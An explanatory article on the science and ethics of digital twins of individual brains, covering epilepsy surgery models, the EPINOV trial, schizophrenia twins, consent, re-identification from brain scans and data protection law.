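# Is it ethical to build digital twins of individual human brains?

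## What is a digital twin of a person's brain?

A digital twin of a brain is a computer model of brain activity that researchers fit to one person's scans and recordings, usually so that doctors can test a treatment on the model before they try it on the patient. A surgical team might, for instance, delete a region from the model to see whether the simulated seizures stop. Existing brain twins reproduce some measurable features of a person's brain activity and leave out nearly everything else about that brain. Nobody has built a full replica, also called a whole brain emulation, which would simulate everything relevant in a particular brain. The two raise different ethical questions, but the word "twin" makes them easy to confuse.

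The term "digital twin" comes from engineering. *Epistemic Challenges of Digital Twins & Virtual Brains* (Evers and Salles, 2021) traces it to manufacturing, where Michael Grieves and John Vickers asked for a body of information that "fully describes" a product, from its atoms up to its overall shape. In aviation, a digital twin simulates how the material of an airframe changes with use, and engineers use it to estimate the probability that a part will fail. Sensors on the machine send data to the model, and people use the model's predictions to decide how to run or repair the machine. Other groups later applied the idea to mines, weather systems and the human heart.

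Digital twins reached European neuroscience through the Human Brain Project, the European Union's flagship brain research programme, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers at over 140 universities, hospitals and research centres. Its researchers wanted brain twins mainly for clinical use, first in epilepsy and later in other disorders such as schizophrenia. Brains vary a great deal, and two patients can react quite differently to the same intervention, so a model of the average brain is of limited use in treating an individual patient. The project also produced EBRAINS, a shared digital platform of data, models and computing tools. *The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024) reports that EBRAINS is now on the roadmap that guides European research infrastructure.

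The Human Brain Project had philosophers on staff, including Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco of Uppsala University and Arleen Salles of the Centro de Investigaciones Filosóficas in Buenos Aires. They practise what Evers calls fundamental neuroethics, which examines the concepts of brain science (what counts as a "model", or as "consciousness") before judging its applications. They know the project's work closely, but they are not outsiders to it. The project funded Evers and Salles's 2021 paper, in which they credit the scientific account of virtual brains to Viktor Jirsa and Maxime Guye, who develop such models.

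### How The Virtual Brain builds a model

Many brain twins run on The Virtual Brain, an open-source simulation program. It runs brain network models, which represent each region of the brain with one group of equations and link the regions according to the person's own anatomy.

Building a digital twin begins with an MRI scan, which software divides into regions using a standard atlas. A second kind of scan, diffusion MRI, measures how water moves through the brain's white matter. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can trace the likely routes of fibre bundles between regions. The number of traced fibres serves as a measure of each connection's strength. The resulting map, called the connectome, is inferred, because the scan does not show individual fibres. The map also cannot show which direction signals travel along a bundle.

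Next, each region gets equations for its average activity. The model does not follow individual neurons, only quantities such as the mean firing rate of a whole population. In a common general form, the equation for region *i* is:

dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ, θᵢ) + G · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · S(xⱼ(t − τᵢⱼ)) + σ · ξᵢ(t)

The left side is the rate at which the region's activity changes. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

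- xᵢ is the state of region *i* at time *t*, often several numbers rather than one.
- f is the local dynamics, the rule for how the region would behave if nothing else reached it.
- θᵢ stands for the region's own parameters, such as how excitable it is.
- wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from region *j* to region *i*, taken from the connectome.
- τᵢⱼ is the delay, which equals the length of the connection divided by the speed of the signal. A signal that travels 10 centimetres at 5 metres per second arrives 20 milliseconds late.
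- S converts the activity of the distant region into an input, and Σⱼ adds up the inputs from all the other regions.
- G is a single number that turns all the long-range connections up or down together.
- ξᵢ is random noise, and σ sets its size. It stands in for everything that the model leaves out.

The computer solves these equations in very small time steps to simulate the activity of every region over time. No hospital can record that activity directly in every region, so a further calculation converts the simulated activity into the signal an instrument would pick up: the voltages that EEG electrodes measure on the scalp, the magnetic fields that MEG measures outside the head, or the changes in blood oxygen that functional MRI (fMRI) measures.

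Researchers then fit the model to the person by running it with many values of G and of the θ parameters, comparing the simulated signals with the person's real ones, and keeping the values that give the closest match. They usually match summary features, such as how strongly the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together, because noise makes it infeasible to match a recording moment by moment. Quite different values can produce nearly the same features, so a good fit does not prove that the values are the true ones for that brain.

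A brain model with 90 regions has a connection matrix of 90 rows and 90 columns, or 8,100 entries. The 90 diagonal entries would link each region to itself, and every other connection appears twice because diffusion MRI doesn't show direction, which leaves 4,005 separate connection strengths. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so if all 90 regions are cortical, each represents roughly 180 million neurons on average. (The often-quoted figure of 86 billion is for the whole brain, and most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which many such models omit.) Evers and Salles give a figure of about 10,000 synapses per neuron, so the cortex would have some 160 trillion synapses, compared with the model's 4,005 connection strengths.

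A brain twin also need not take all its detail from the person. As Evers and Salles explain, a model that used only data from the living subject would have poor spatial resolution, because non-invasive scans are coarse. Modellers can add fine anatomical data from post-mortem brains, but then part of the model describes, in their words, "a different brain and not even a living brain". The Human Brain Project chose a hybrid, in which the individual's data constrain a high-resolution model that draws on other sources. The person's own data make the model useful in the clinic, though they are a fairly small part of it.

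### A different method at Stanford

Stanford University is using a similar name for a different project. Its Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described it as an attempt to create a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, an average of about 140 hours each, and to train an AI model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount.

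The recordings will come from a very strong MRI scanner, which locates brain activity to within about a millimetre but measures its timing poorly, and a wearable MEG helmet, which measures timing to the millisecond but locates its source poorly. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reported that none of this had begun by 11 November, when the team was still waiting for an ethics board to approve recruitment.

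In The Virtual Brain, scientists write the equations and fit a modest number of parameters to data. Most of these parameters have a biological meaning. Researchers at Stanford will instead train a large artificial neural network to predict brain responses from examples, much as a language model learns to predict text, without writing equations for each region. A group led by Andreas Tolias, also at Stanford, has done this for part of the mouse brain. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex while mice watched action films, and the trained model could then predict responses to images the mice had not seen.

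The Stanford project plans to begin with a shared model of the human brain rather than models of individuals. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), the project's own web page, describes a plan for "one integrated model" with training "across multiple subjects". It places the study of differences between patients, and the testing of targeted interventions, in the longer term. Dan Yamins, one of the project's leaders, said in a 2025 interview with Weiler, *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, that the model would capture what people's brains have in common and that a model of any individual person would be "quite beyond our capacities at this point". A later team might adjust the shared model to a particular patient. Until that happens, the Stanford model will not represent any particular person, so most of the ethical questions about a brain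 twin's relation to its original will not arise for it, though questions about the 100 volunteers and their recordings will.

### Do these models qualify as twins?

Evers and Salles take three conditions for a digital twin from the engineering literature. The physical object and the model must be seamlessly connected, they must exchange data in real time, and a unique identifier must link objects and models one-to-one.

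They grant, perhaps too quickly, that brain models seem to meet all three conditions. The one-to-one condition is the easiest to meet, since a brain twin starts from one patient's connectome, though the Stanford model fails it. They call a connection "seamless" if an observer could not easily tell the simulated signal from a recorded one, and they point to epilepsy models in which several features of the simulated EEG pass that test. But this test shows only that the outputs are similar, whereas an aircraft engineer would expect an actual link between the model and the aircraft. Modellers also obtain some of that similarity by fitting the model to such signals.

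The case looks weakest on real-time exchange. On a plain reading, a model fitted once does not meet this condition. Suppose a hospital scans a patient in March, fits a model in April and uses it to plan an operation in June. If the patient starts a new drug in May, the model will not change, because nothing passes from the brain to the model after April. Evers and Salles themselves describe two building steps, inferring the connectome and fitting the parameters, and neither updates the model as the person changes.

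The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises a 2026 review that makes the same distinction. Ruohan Zhang, who works on AI for health and led the review, says a twin has to represent a specific individual and stay connected to that person's brain through data. The review describes today's models as largely static. It outlines a path towards models that update as new measurements arrive, and eventually towards closed-loop systems, in which data from the real brain continually correct the model.

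How much a model needs updating depends on its use. A surgeon with one question before an operation can use a static model, provided the brain has not changed much since the scan. The engineering standard is therefore stricter than some medical purposes require. But a model meant to follow a disease for years would need updating, and the patient would have to keep supplying recordings.

Evers and Salles also compare how hard different objects are to twin, based on their complexity (how intricate they are) and their transparency (how well people understand them). An aeroplane is complex but transparent, because people designed it and know what each part does. The heart is better understood than the brain and simpler, at least in function. The brain is extremely complex, and science has no well-integrated theory of how it works. It also constantly exchanges signals with the rest of the body,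 and its state at any moment depends on everything the person has lived through. According to Evers and Salles, a model that leaves out the body and the person's experience has severely limited fidelity.

They ask whether, given all this, trying to twin a brain is even rational, and answer that it can be if researchers are modest in their goals and in how they interpret the results. That seems right for models with a narrow purpose. To predict how a seizure spreads, a modeller needs a workable account of seizures and of the connections between brain regions, but doesn't need to know how the same brain stores a memory.

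The Stanford approach also complicates the transparency scale, since a neural network might predict brain activity well without anyone understanding why. Researchers disagree about whether that would count as progress. In The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debate whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body as well. Prediction may be enough for a patient, but a doctor who can't explain why a model recommends something will find it harder to notice when the model is wrong.

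### The argument over the name

Evers and Salles accept that brain models seem to meet the formal conditions for a digital twin, but they want researchers to drop the word "twin" because most people who hear it will think of a copy. Brain models reproduce at most a few targeted functions, so the word implies more fidelity than they have or need. It also raises ethical questions that the actual models do not. If a team had built a second version of someone's brain, people would have to ask what moral status it had and where the boundary between persons and objects now lay. Doctors can use a limited model to work on a disease without raising these questions, so its lack of likeness to the brain may be an advantage.

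They consider "virtual brain" little better. It doesn't imply a family likeness, but it still suggests that a whole brain exists somewhere in digital form, when the model covers only certain connections and functions. They find faults in other terms too. "Digital cousin" would need a rule for when a twin becomes a cousin, and "computational brain model" is accurate but so general that it could apply to almost anything. They lean towards modest terms such as "targeted brain model" without settling on one.

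Evers and Salles think the name matters because a misleading one creates unrealistic hopes and unfounded fears, which both erode public trust. Their evidence is thin, since they cite research in which lay people found neuroscientific language especially persuasive, but no study of what patients take "digital twin" to mean. Later events have given them some support. The phrase can now refer to a surgical model of a single patient's epilepsy or to an AI model of what 100 volunteers have in common. A newspaper reader has little chance of knowing which is meant, and a patient who signs a consent form may not know either.

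Amunts and colleagues, by contrast, keep the term "digital twin" but limit it to models that serve a particular purpose, and they regard a full replica of a brain as unachievable. On this view, the purpose determines what goes into the model and how it should be judged. A twin built to locate the source of seizures is good if it does so, but that success gives no reason to trust it on depression. Evers, Salles and Jirsa are all among the paper's more than one hundred authors, and the text went through over two years of open comment, so the definition is better read as wording that a large and divided community could accept than as one side's reply to the other. It answers the conceptual complaint, because a purpose-built model isn't presented as a copy. It does less about the public's likely misunderstanding, since people outside the field will hear the term without the definition.

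One reason Evers and Salles give for thinking a full replica is unachievable is that maximal realism would require the position and momentum of every molecule in the brain, which nobody could measure. But a much coarser copy would do if the neurons and their synapses carried everything relevant. Scientists can already map every synapse in a roundworm with 302 neurons. For humans, according to the University of Warwick, such a map is "currently far beyond technical and economic feasibility". Computing power is a smaller problem, since supercomputers already run simulations with as many simplified neurons as a human brain has, but nobody can measure one living person's brain finely enough to say how those neurons should be connected.

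## What could patients gain, and what has been shown so far?

The ethical case for brain twins starts from the fact that patients respond differently to the same treatment. A large trial can show that a drug works on average, but not whether it will work for a particular patient. In schizophrenia, 30% to 50% of patients respond inadequately to existing antipsychotics, according to EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twin*. Doctors often have to try one drug after another while the patient stays ill. In epilepsy, surgery may remove brain tissue without stopping the seizures.

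A simulated treatment can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone. Lia Domide, whose company Codemart is a partner in a European project on brain twins for schizophrenia, told EBRAINS that people now see the twin as an ethical "guinea pig" rather than an avatar that "steals your soul". The comparison is a little generous, because a real guinea pig can surprise researchers by reacting in ways that a model's equations don't allow. A doctor who trusts a wrong simulation can still harm the patient, so the ethical case for twins depends on how well they predict how real brains respond.

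### How the Virtual Epileptic Patient works

The most advanced use of digital brain twins is in epilepsy. Drugs don't control seizures in about a third of the 50 million people with the condition. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the epileptogenic zone, the network of regions where seizures start. But 40% to 50% of patients still have seizures afterwards, and that share has barely improved in 50 years. One reason is that the zone is hard to find. When scans are not enough, doctors implant 10 to 15 thin electrodes in the brain and wait for a seizure, a method called stereo-EEG. Each electrode detects activity only in the tissue near it, so much of the brain goes unrecorded.

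The Virtual Epileptic Patient, which Viktor Jirsa's group at Aix-Marseille University developed on The Virtual Brain, is meant to fill those gaps. It divides the brain into 162 regions and gives each one a set of equations called the Epileptor, which can switch between normal activity and seizures. In its simplest form there are two equations for region *i*:

dxᵢ/dt = 4.1 − xᵢ³ − 2xᵢ² − zᵢ

dzᵢ/dt = (1/T) · [4(xᵢ − eᵢ) − zᵢ − G · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)]

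Here xᵢ is the region's fast activity. The slow variable zᵢ stands for conditions such as oxygen and ion levels, which govern when a seizure starts and stops, and T is a large number that makes zᵢ change slowly. The symbols wᵢⱼ and G mean the same as in the general equation for brain network models. Doctors want to know eᵢ, the region's excitability.

In a region with no connections, neither x nor z changes at rest, so z must equal both 4.1 − x³ − 2x² and 4(x − e). This resting state is stable while x is below −4/3. At x = −4/3, the first expression gives z ≈ 2.915, and the second then gives e ≈ −2.06. A region with excitability below this value stays quiet, and a region slightly above it has seizures on its own.

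Connections let a seizure spread. When region *j* is seizing, xⱼ is higher than xᵢ, so the last term lowers zᵢ, which raises xᵢ. This can start a seizure in a quiet region seconds after its neighbour's. A region's threshold therefore depends on its connections, so excitability alone doesn't identify the epileptogenic zone.

Since nobody can measure excitability directly, the software estimates it by fitting the model to electrode recordings of the patient's seizures. Doctors can also supply prior information, such as a lesion visible on MRI. One version of the procedure repeats the estimate 100 times, leaving out a random sensor each time, to check how much the result depends on any single sensor. The software then scores each region by how early it starts to seize in the fitted model. The team can then delete regions from the model and rerun it, which they call virtual surgery.

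### The early epilepsy studies

Proix, Bartolomei and colleagues (2016) studied the first cohort, of 15 patients, in *Individual structural connectivity defines propagation networks in partial epilepsy*. Clinicians identified the regions where seizures started, and the model predicted only where they would spread. The predictions matched the clinicians' judgement and the electrode recordings better than chance. Patients also tended to do worse after surgery if the model predicted spread into many regions that the electrodes had not covered, although this relationship was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

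The team also tested whether the model needed the patient's own connectome. Scrambling the connections made the predictions clearly worse, but replacing the patient's connectome with those of five other people made them only slightly worse, and the difference was not significant for every patient. The 2016 preprint nevertheless presented individual connectivity as its main finding. The abstract of the published version, *Individual brain structure and modelling predict seizure propagation* (2017), states that patient-specific connectivity did not reliably improve the models. This is a problem for the idea of a twin, since a model that works about as well with a stranger's connectome is to that extent a model of people in general. But it may be useful in practice. Proix and colleagues suggested that doctors could use a ready-made catalogue of seizure patterns and skip the diffusion scan.

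Wang, Woodman and colleagues ran a larger test in *Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP)*, a preprint posted in January 2022. They applied the full procedure to past data from 53 patients and compared the results with the clinicians' own estimates of the epileptogenic zone. On average, 61% of the regions that the model flagged were also on the clinicians' list, and the model found 48% of the regions on that list. Surgery fails so often that the clinicians' list can't be treated as correct, so these figures measure only agreement with clinicians. To address this problem, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, built 30 simulated patients whose seizures start in known regions. These simulations can show whether a method finds the right regions when the brain behaves like the model, but it is uncertain whether a real patient's brain does.

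Surgical outcomes are a better check. For 25 of the patients, Wang and colleagues compared the flagged regions with the tissue that surgeons had removed. Among the 12 who became seizure-free, an average of 2.8% of flagged regions lay outside the removed tissue, compared with 40.7% among the 13 who still had seizures. We would expect this difference if the model had correctly identified regions that the surgeons left behind. But 25 patients is a small group, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large operations contributed to the 2.8% figure. A surgeon who removes a lot of tissue will remove most flagged regions whether or not the model is right.

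One patient's case tested the model more directly. The model flagged three regions in a woman with left frontal epilepsy, and her clinicians had identified only two of them. Surgeons removed those two, along with three other regions to reach them, and her seizures became less frequent but did not stop. In *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*, Jirsa later told Physics World that surgeons had since removed the third region and that she had been free of seizures for the five months after that. The team had named that region in the preprint before the second operation, so they did not pick it with hindsight. Still, this is one patient with a short follow-up, and removing more tissue might have helped her for other reasons.

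The model might also let surgeons remove less tissue. In another case, surgeons removed 19 regions and the seizures stopped. Virtual surgery suggested that removing four would have been enough, or six under a different setting for the overall strength of the connections. Removing fewer regions could preserve abilities that the larger operation puts at risk. Nobody can test the claim in that patient, because surgeons have already removed all 19 regions.

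### The EPINOV trial

EPINOV, a French randomised trial of the Virtual Epileptic Patient, should provide much stronger evidence. It enrolled 356 patients at 12 centres, and by November 2023 the team had produced 166 reports from the models, according to the Institute of Systems Neuroscience's *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023). Doctors see the model's results when planning surgery for one group of patients but not for the other. The registry record, which trials.co reproduces as *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)* (2018), defines success as freedom from seizures, without disabling side effects, 12 months later.

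No comparison of the two groups appears to have been published by early December 2026. At a conference in December 2025, Jirsa presented what EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* called "first insights", and a colleague showed two case studies. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026 and the data analysis to follow in Marseille. Another EBRAINS article describes the analysis as already under way and gives the number of patients as 400.

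The design suits the ethical question because it measures whether patients do better when their doctors have a twin to consult. But the trial is open-label, so doctors know which group each patient is in, and clinical judgement decides whether a side effect counts as disabling. The trial is also too small to detect a modest benefit. If there were 178 patients in each group, all had surgery, and it succeeded for half of those without a model, a rise to 65% would reach statistical significance about four times out of five, but a rise to 55% would usually go undetected. A disappointing result would therefore not prove the models useless, and it might also arise because surgeons saw the model's advice and did not follow it.

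Even a good result would not put the software into hospitals straight away. Jean-Marc Ferrier runs VB-Tech, the company the project set up to sell the technology, and said at the same conference that the commercial version would need further clinical investigation. Fabrice Bartolomei, who coordinates EPINOV, also co-wrote both earlier studies, which is a good reason for people with no stake in the method to run a second trial.

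### Schizophrenia

The EBRAINS-led Virtual Brain Twin project is trying to do something similar for psychosis. It has 10 million euros from the European Commission and runs from January 2024 to December 2027, with Jirsa as scientific director. It aims to help doctors choose the type and dose of a drug, and perhaps to explore brain stimulation or lifestyle changes.

Schizophrenia is harder to model than epilepsy. Electrodes can record a seizure, and surgeons can compare a model's prediction with the tissue they removed, but schizophrenia has no single location in the brain for a model to find. *Virtual brain twins* (Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues, 2024) proposes fitting two kinds of parameter for each patient: the balance between excitation and inhibition within regions, and the strength of the links that signalling chemicals such as dopamine affect. The project's researchers begin with detailed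 simulations of brain regions, which take hours or days on a supercomputer. They use AI to reduce these to faster models, which they then fit to the patient's MRI scans.

In its first 18 months, to June 2025, the project produced mostly tools. *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, lists automated software for processing MRI scans, simplified models of the hippocampus, thalamus and striatum, and a whole-brain model that includes the dopamine system. The team also linked some of the model's parameters to groups of symptoms, and social science partners worked on ethics and consent. None of this shows that using a twin can lead to a better choice of drug for any patient. A trial in Marseille and Munich is due to begin in early 2027, less than a year before the funding ends.

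*Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network underlying mental illness*, a March 2026 preprint from another group, reports results that come closer to treatment. The researchers built models of individual people and turned excitatory and inhibitory signalling up or down in them. Each model's response predicted how that person's symptoms later developed, and brain scans from a separate drug study agreed with the predicted network responses. These results go beyond matching existing scans, but the drug data concern changes in brain activity, and a drug can change someone's brain activity without making them feel better.

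### Why a good fit is not a prediction

In the largest study so far, reported in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in November 2026, a team modelled 6,986 people in 16 countries, nearly 20 times as many as EPINOV enrolled. The team has not yet tested whether its models can predict how a person will change or respond to treatment.

Two models that fit a patient's scan equally well may predict different responses to a treatment, because quite different parameter values can fit the same data. Suppose a scan reveals only the product of a region's excitability and the strength of its connections, and that product is 6. A model with excitability 2 and strength 3 fits perfectly, and so does one with excitability 3 and strength 2. If a drug then raises excitability by 1, the first model predicts a product of 9 and the second predicts 8. The original scan can't show which is right, and scanning thousands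 more people in the same way wouldn't help, because every scan would have the same ambiguity.

Researchers can make the test harder by hiding some of the data from the model. *Data-driven method to infer the seizure propagation patterns in an epileptic brain* (Sip, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) tested, in 45 epilepsy patients, whether a model could infer if and when a seizure had reached regions whose recordings were hidden from it. The model did better than an estimate that ignored the brain's connections, but no better than a simpler estimate that used them. A successful prediction may therefore owe little to the model's more complex parts.

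Predicting a later scan is harder still, since the person may have aged, fallen ill or started a new drug in the meantime. To predict a treatment's effect, the model must also correctly represent what the treatment does to the brain. Some patients would improve anyway, so to show that the predictions help, researchers have to compare patients whose doctors used them with similar patients whose doctors did not. Of the projects described here, only EPINOV has got as far as running that comparison.

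### What a twin could not settle

Comerci, Mosetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can digital brain twins dissolve the uncertainties surrounding unresponsive wakefulness?* that some of the hardest decisions would stay hard even if the predictions became reliable. They consider patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, also known as the vegetative state, who open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles but show no behavioural sign of awareness. The argument is about a hypothetical tool, since nobody has yet built a brain twin for this condition.

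In a study that Comerci and colleagues cite, 43% of 40 patients with this diagnosis had been misdiagnosed. Recovery is hard to predict, and trials of new treatments are few and small because the patients are vulnerable and can't consent. An accurate twin might improve the diagnosis, estimate the chance of recovery and let researchers test drugs in simulation before giving them to patients.

A relative who must decide whether to withdraw artificial nutrition faces factual uncertainty, such as whether the patient will wake up, and moral uncertainty, such as whether it is permissible to let someone die who will not. Comerci and colleagues think a twin could reduce the factual uncertainty without settling the moral question. In one of their invented cases, a woman's religion treats the withdrawal of nutrition as killing, and her husband intends to respect that. A twin then predicts that she will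 never recover and that she is in constant pain. This leaves him less sure what to do, because he now has to weigh her convictions against her suffering. In the other case, a mother learns that her five-year-old son has a 40% chance of recovery, but with a severe cognitive disability. She still has to judge whether that life would be good for him, and Comerci and colleagues note that people without disabilities often underestimate how good disabled people find their own lives.

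A brain twin simulates activity, so in the first case doctors would need a well-supported theory of which activity is painful before they could infer pain from the simulation. A finding of constant pain would also overturn the diagnosis, since a patient in pain is aware of something.

The main argument still holds despite these problems, though it applies to any medical test, not just digital twins. It also allows that facts sometimes settle the matter. If a patient had said that she wanted treatment to continue only while she had some chance of waking, her family would know what to do once they had a reliable prognosis. When the facts don't settle the matter, the husband in the example is still better off knowing about the pain, even though it makes his decision harder, because otherwise he would have kept his wife alive without knowing that she was suffering.

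## What could go wrong for the person whose brain is modelled?

Ines, an invented patient, is 26 and has schizophrenia. Her first antipsychotic didn't stop the voices she hears, and she is back in hospital with an acute episode. Her psychiatrist suggests an MRI scan, which a hospital team would use to build a twin of her brain and simulate the effects of several drugs. Nobody has yet shown that this helps doctors choose better. The scan carries little physical risk, and the risks to Ines come mostly from what other people later do with her scan data, her model and its predictions.

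### Consent during an acute episode

Ines has to agree to the scan before anyone knows what the model will show. *Digital doppelgangers in psychiatry* points out that patients may not anticipate what others will infer from their data, and that they may lose the ability to decide just when monitoring is most useful. Psychosis doesn't automatically remove that ability, so her doctors have to judge whether she can understand this particular choice today, and the answer may be different a week later.

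The article recommends that patients write advance directives while they are well, and that clinics let them accept some uses of their data, refuse others and change their minds at any time. Ines could then allow a twin for her own treatment but not for research. A directive works less well for uses nobody had thought of when she wrote it. It also doesn't settle what staff should do if it permits the scan but Ines, now ill and frightened, refuses. They can usually wait, because doctors can start a drug without a twin.

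Ines also needs to be able to refuse a digital twin without getting worse care. Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) call this a "refusal floor" in *Cognitive Digital Twins*. They write about models of how a particular person thinks and decides, which go well beyond a brain network model, but the point applies here too. If a hospital offered its newest treatments only to patients with digital twins, her consent would mean little.

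### Why deleting her name is not enough

Before sharing the scan with researchers, the hospital removes Ines's name and date of birth, but the image still contains her face. Christopher Schwarz and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, photographed 84 volunteers and reconstructed faces from their head scans. Face-recognition software correctly matched 70 of the volunteers (83%) to their scans as its first choice. Hospitals can blur or delete the face in the image, which makes matching harder.

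A person's pattern of brain activity can identify them within a group. In *Functional connectome fingerprinting* (2015), Emily Finn, Xilin Shen and colleagues used fMRI scans of 126 people taken on two different days. For each scan, they calculated how strongly the activity of every pair of brain regions rose and fell together. They then used a program to match each person's pattern from one day to their pattern from the other. When people were at rest in both scans, the program matched 117 of the 126 correctly (about 93%), and 119 (about 94%) when the matching was run in the opposite direction. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Accuracy fell as low as 54% when people were doing different things in the two scans.

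Modellers often use these patterns to fit a brain twin, so a hospital that scrambled them could no longer use the data for that purpose. The danger is smaller than the percentages suggest, though. To find Ines this way, someone would need a second scan already labelled with her name. Picking one person out of 126 is also easier than picking one out of a million. Few people outside hospitals and research groups hold such scans today, but that could change as databases grow.

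The proposed safeguard is controlled access. eBRAIN-Health's *From Brain Science to Trusted Digital Health Services* (2026) describes a Health Data Cloud, a "secure and federated" system meant partly for developing brain twins. In a federated system, institutions generally keep their own data and let approved researchers run analyses on them, so fewer copies circulate. This protects well against theft and careless sharing, but less well against an approved user whose purpose Ines would have objected to.

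### Are the fitted parameters personal data?

From the scans, the team estimates the strength of each connection, the excitability of each region and perhaps the influence of dopamine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The hospital has to link these parameters to Ines in order to treat her, so they are personal data when the hospital holds them. Because they also concern her illness, they are health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.

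The answer is less clear once the hospital sends Ines's file elsewhere without her name. A table of 4,005 separate connection strengths might identify her to someone who had another of her scans, whereas a single number for their overall strength could fit thousands of people. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The GDPR could therefore protect Ines's file at the hospital but not at a software company.

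Some regulators want to be more cautious. heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies* reports that the Berlin Group, an international working group on data protection, advises organisations to treat both direct and derived neurodata as potentially sensitive. A brain model's fitted parameters are clearly derived data. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe include neuroimaging in their definition of neural data, but only if the data are already personal, so they don't settle how to treat a file with no name attached.

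Ines also has a right to accurate data. Morrison Foerster (2024), a law firm, summarises a report in which the European and Spanish data protection authorities warn that accuracy is hard to ensure for neural data, because brains change and people draw false inferences from recordings. If Ines disputed the twin's value for her dopamine system, nobody could tell her the correct one, because a model that fits her data well may still have the wrong values. The hospital could at least record how uncertain the estimate was and when the scan took place.

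### Reuse, withdrawal and control

A company might later ask the hospital for its scans to train a commercial product. Ines was scanned to get a better drug, and she may not want to help build a product. There will still be demand for her data. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, quotes the OECD as calling neurodata an increasingly valuable resource for product development and personalisation. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe brain foundation models, general-purpose AI systems that developers train on large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks. They argue that brain data have a stronger claim to protection than text or images, because the data come from people's bodies and researchers have traditionally collected them under tight clinical and research rules.

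An insurer would worry Ines more. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine an insurer using a clinic's model to estimate whether a patient will keep taking his medication, and they want a new justification, review and consent before a model is put to a new use like this. EU law offers some protection. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will let companies as well as universities apply to reuse health data, mostly from March 2029. It gives patients a right to opt out and forbids recipients to use the data to refuse someone insurance or raise their premiums. The ban covers only data that an insurer gets through this system, and Ines might still give an insurer her results if it asked for them.

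The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for laws that regulate uses, so that basic research can continue. This approach fits the insurer's case, since an insurer can use the same parameters against a policyholder that a psychiatrist uses to help a patient. But such a law works only if someone can detect forbidden uses, and Ines would have no way of knowing why her premium went up. She also needs some control over who receives the data.

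If Ines changes her mind, the hospital can delete her own twin, although it may have to keep the clinical record of how it treated her. Removing her from a shared model is harder. If a team had only averaged one parameter over 500 patients, it could subtract her value from the total and divide by 499. But a neural network trained on the same patients has no separate part that comes from her alone, so the reliable way to remove her influence is to retrain it without her. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and there are exceptions to the right to erasure where deletion would seriously impair research. To be honest with her, the hospital should explain before the scan what it can undo.

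Matthias Braun, an ethicist at the University of Bonn, gives a reason other than privacy for taking people's control over their twins seriously. In *Represent Me: Please!* (2021), he treats a medical simulation as "a sort of surrogate" for the person in a specific context (quoted in Barnhart, *Digitizing Dignity*, 2025). The simulation is never in exactly the same time and place as the person, so doctors can consult it and act on what it shows when she is absent or has changed. For Braun, the ethical question concerns how the embodied person and her twin interact, and a good likeness doesn't settle it. She should have a continuing say in how the twin represents her, and in later work he defends dynamic consent, which she can alter or withdraw as the context changes.

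The argument applies to crude models as well as detailed ones, since people can treat either as a stand-in for the person. But Ines's control needs a limit, because the twin would be useless to her doctor if she could change any parameter she disliked. It makes more sense to let her decide who may run the model and for what purpose, see the results, and have her disagreement recorded next to them. Bonagiri and colleagues take a similar position. They reject ownership as the wrong way to think about such models and call instead for enforceable rights to access, correct, delete and object. Ownership would also be a weak protection, since an owner can sell the model. How hospitals can put this kind of control into practice is still being worked out, and designing practical ways to do so is one aim of the EU-funded SIMTWIN project, according to CORDIS.

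### When the model and the patient disagree

The simulations favour a drug that Ines took for a few weeks two years ago. She tells her psychiatrist that it left her restless and unable to feel anything. The model represents brain activity and perhaps its relation to symptoms, but it may have no variable for how the drug felt to take. The simulations and her account could both be right. In that case the decision depends on how much of this Ines is willing to accept for fewer voices, and her own judgement is a better guide to that than the model.

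A psychiatrist may trust a model of a patient's brain over the patient's own account. Doctors may already doubt what a patient with psychosis says, and a colour map of her brain can look more objective than her memory. Barnhart reports a similar worry from the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, that seemingly objective predictions could bring back medical paternalism. *Datafied Brains and Digital Twins* explains that such models are persuasive partly because processed brain data seem to be deduced from the recording. The data actually rest on inductive inference, a generalisation that may fail in a new case.

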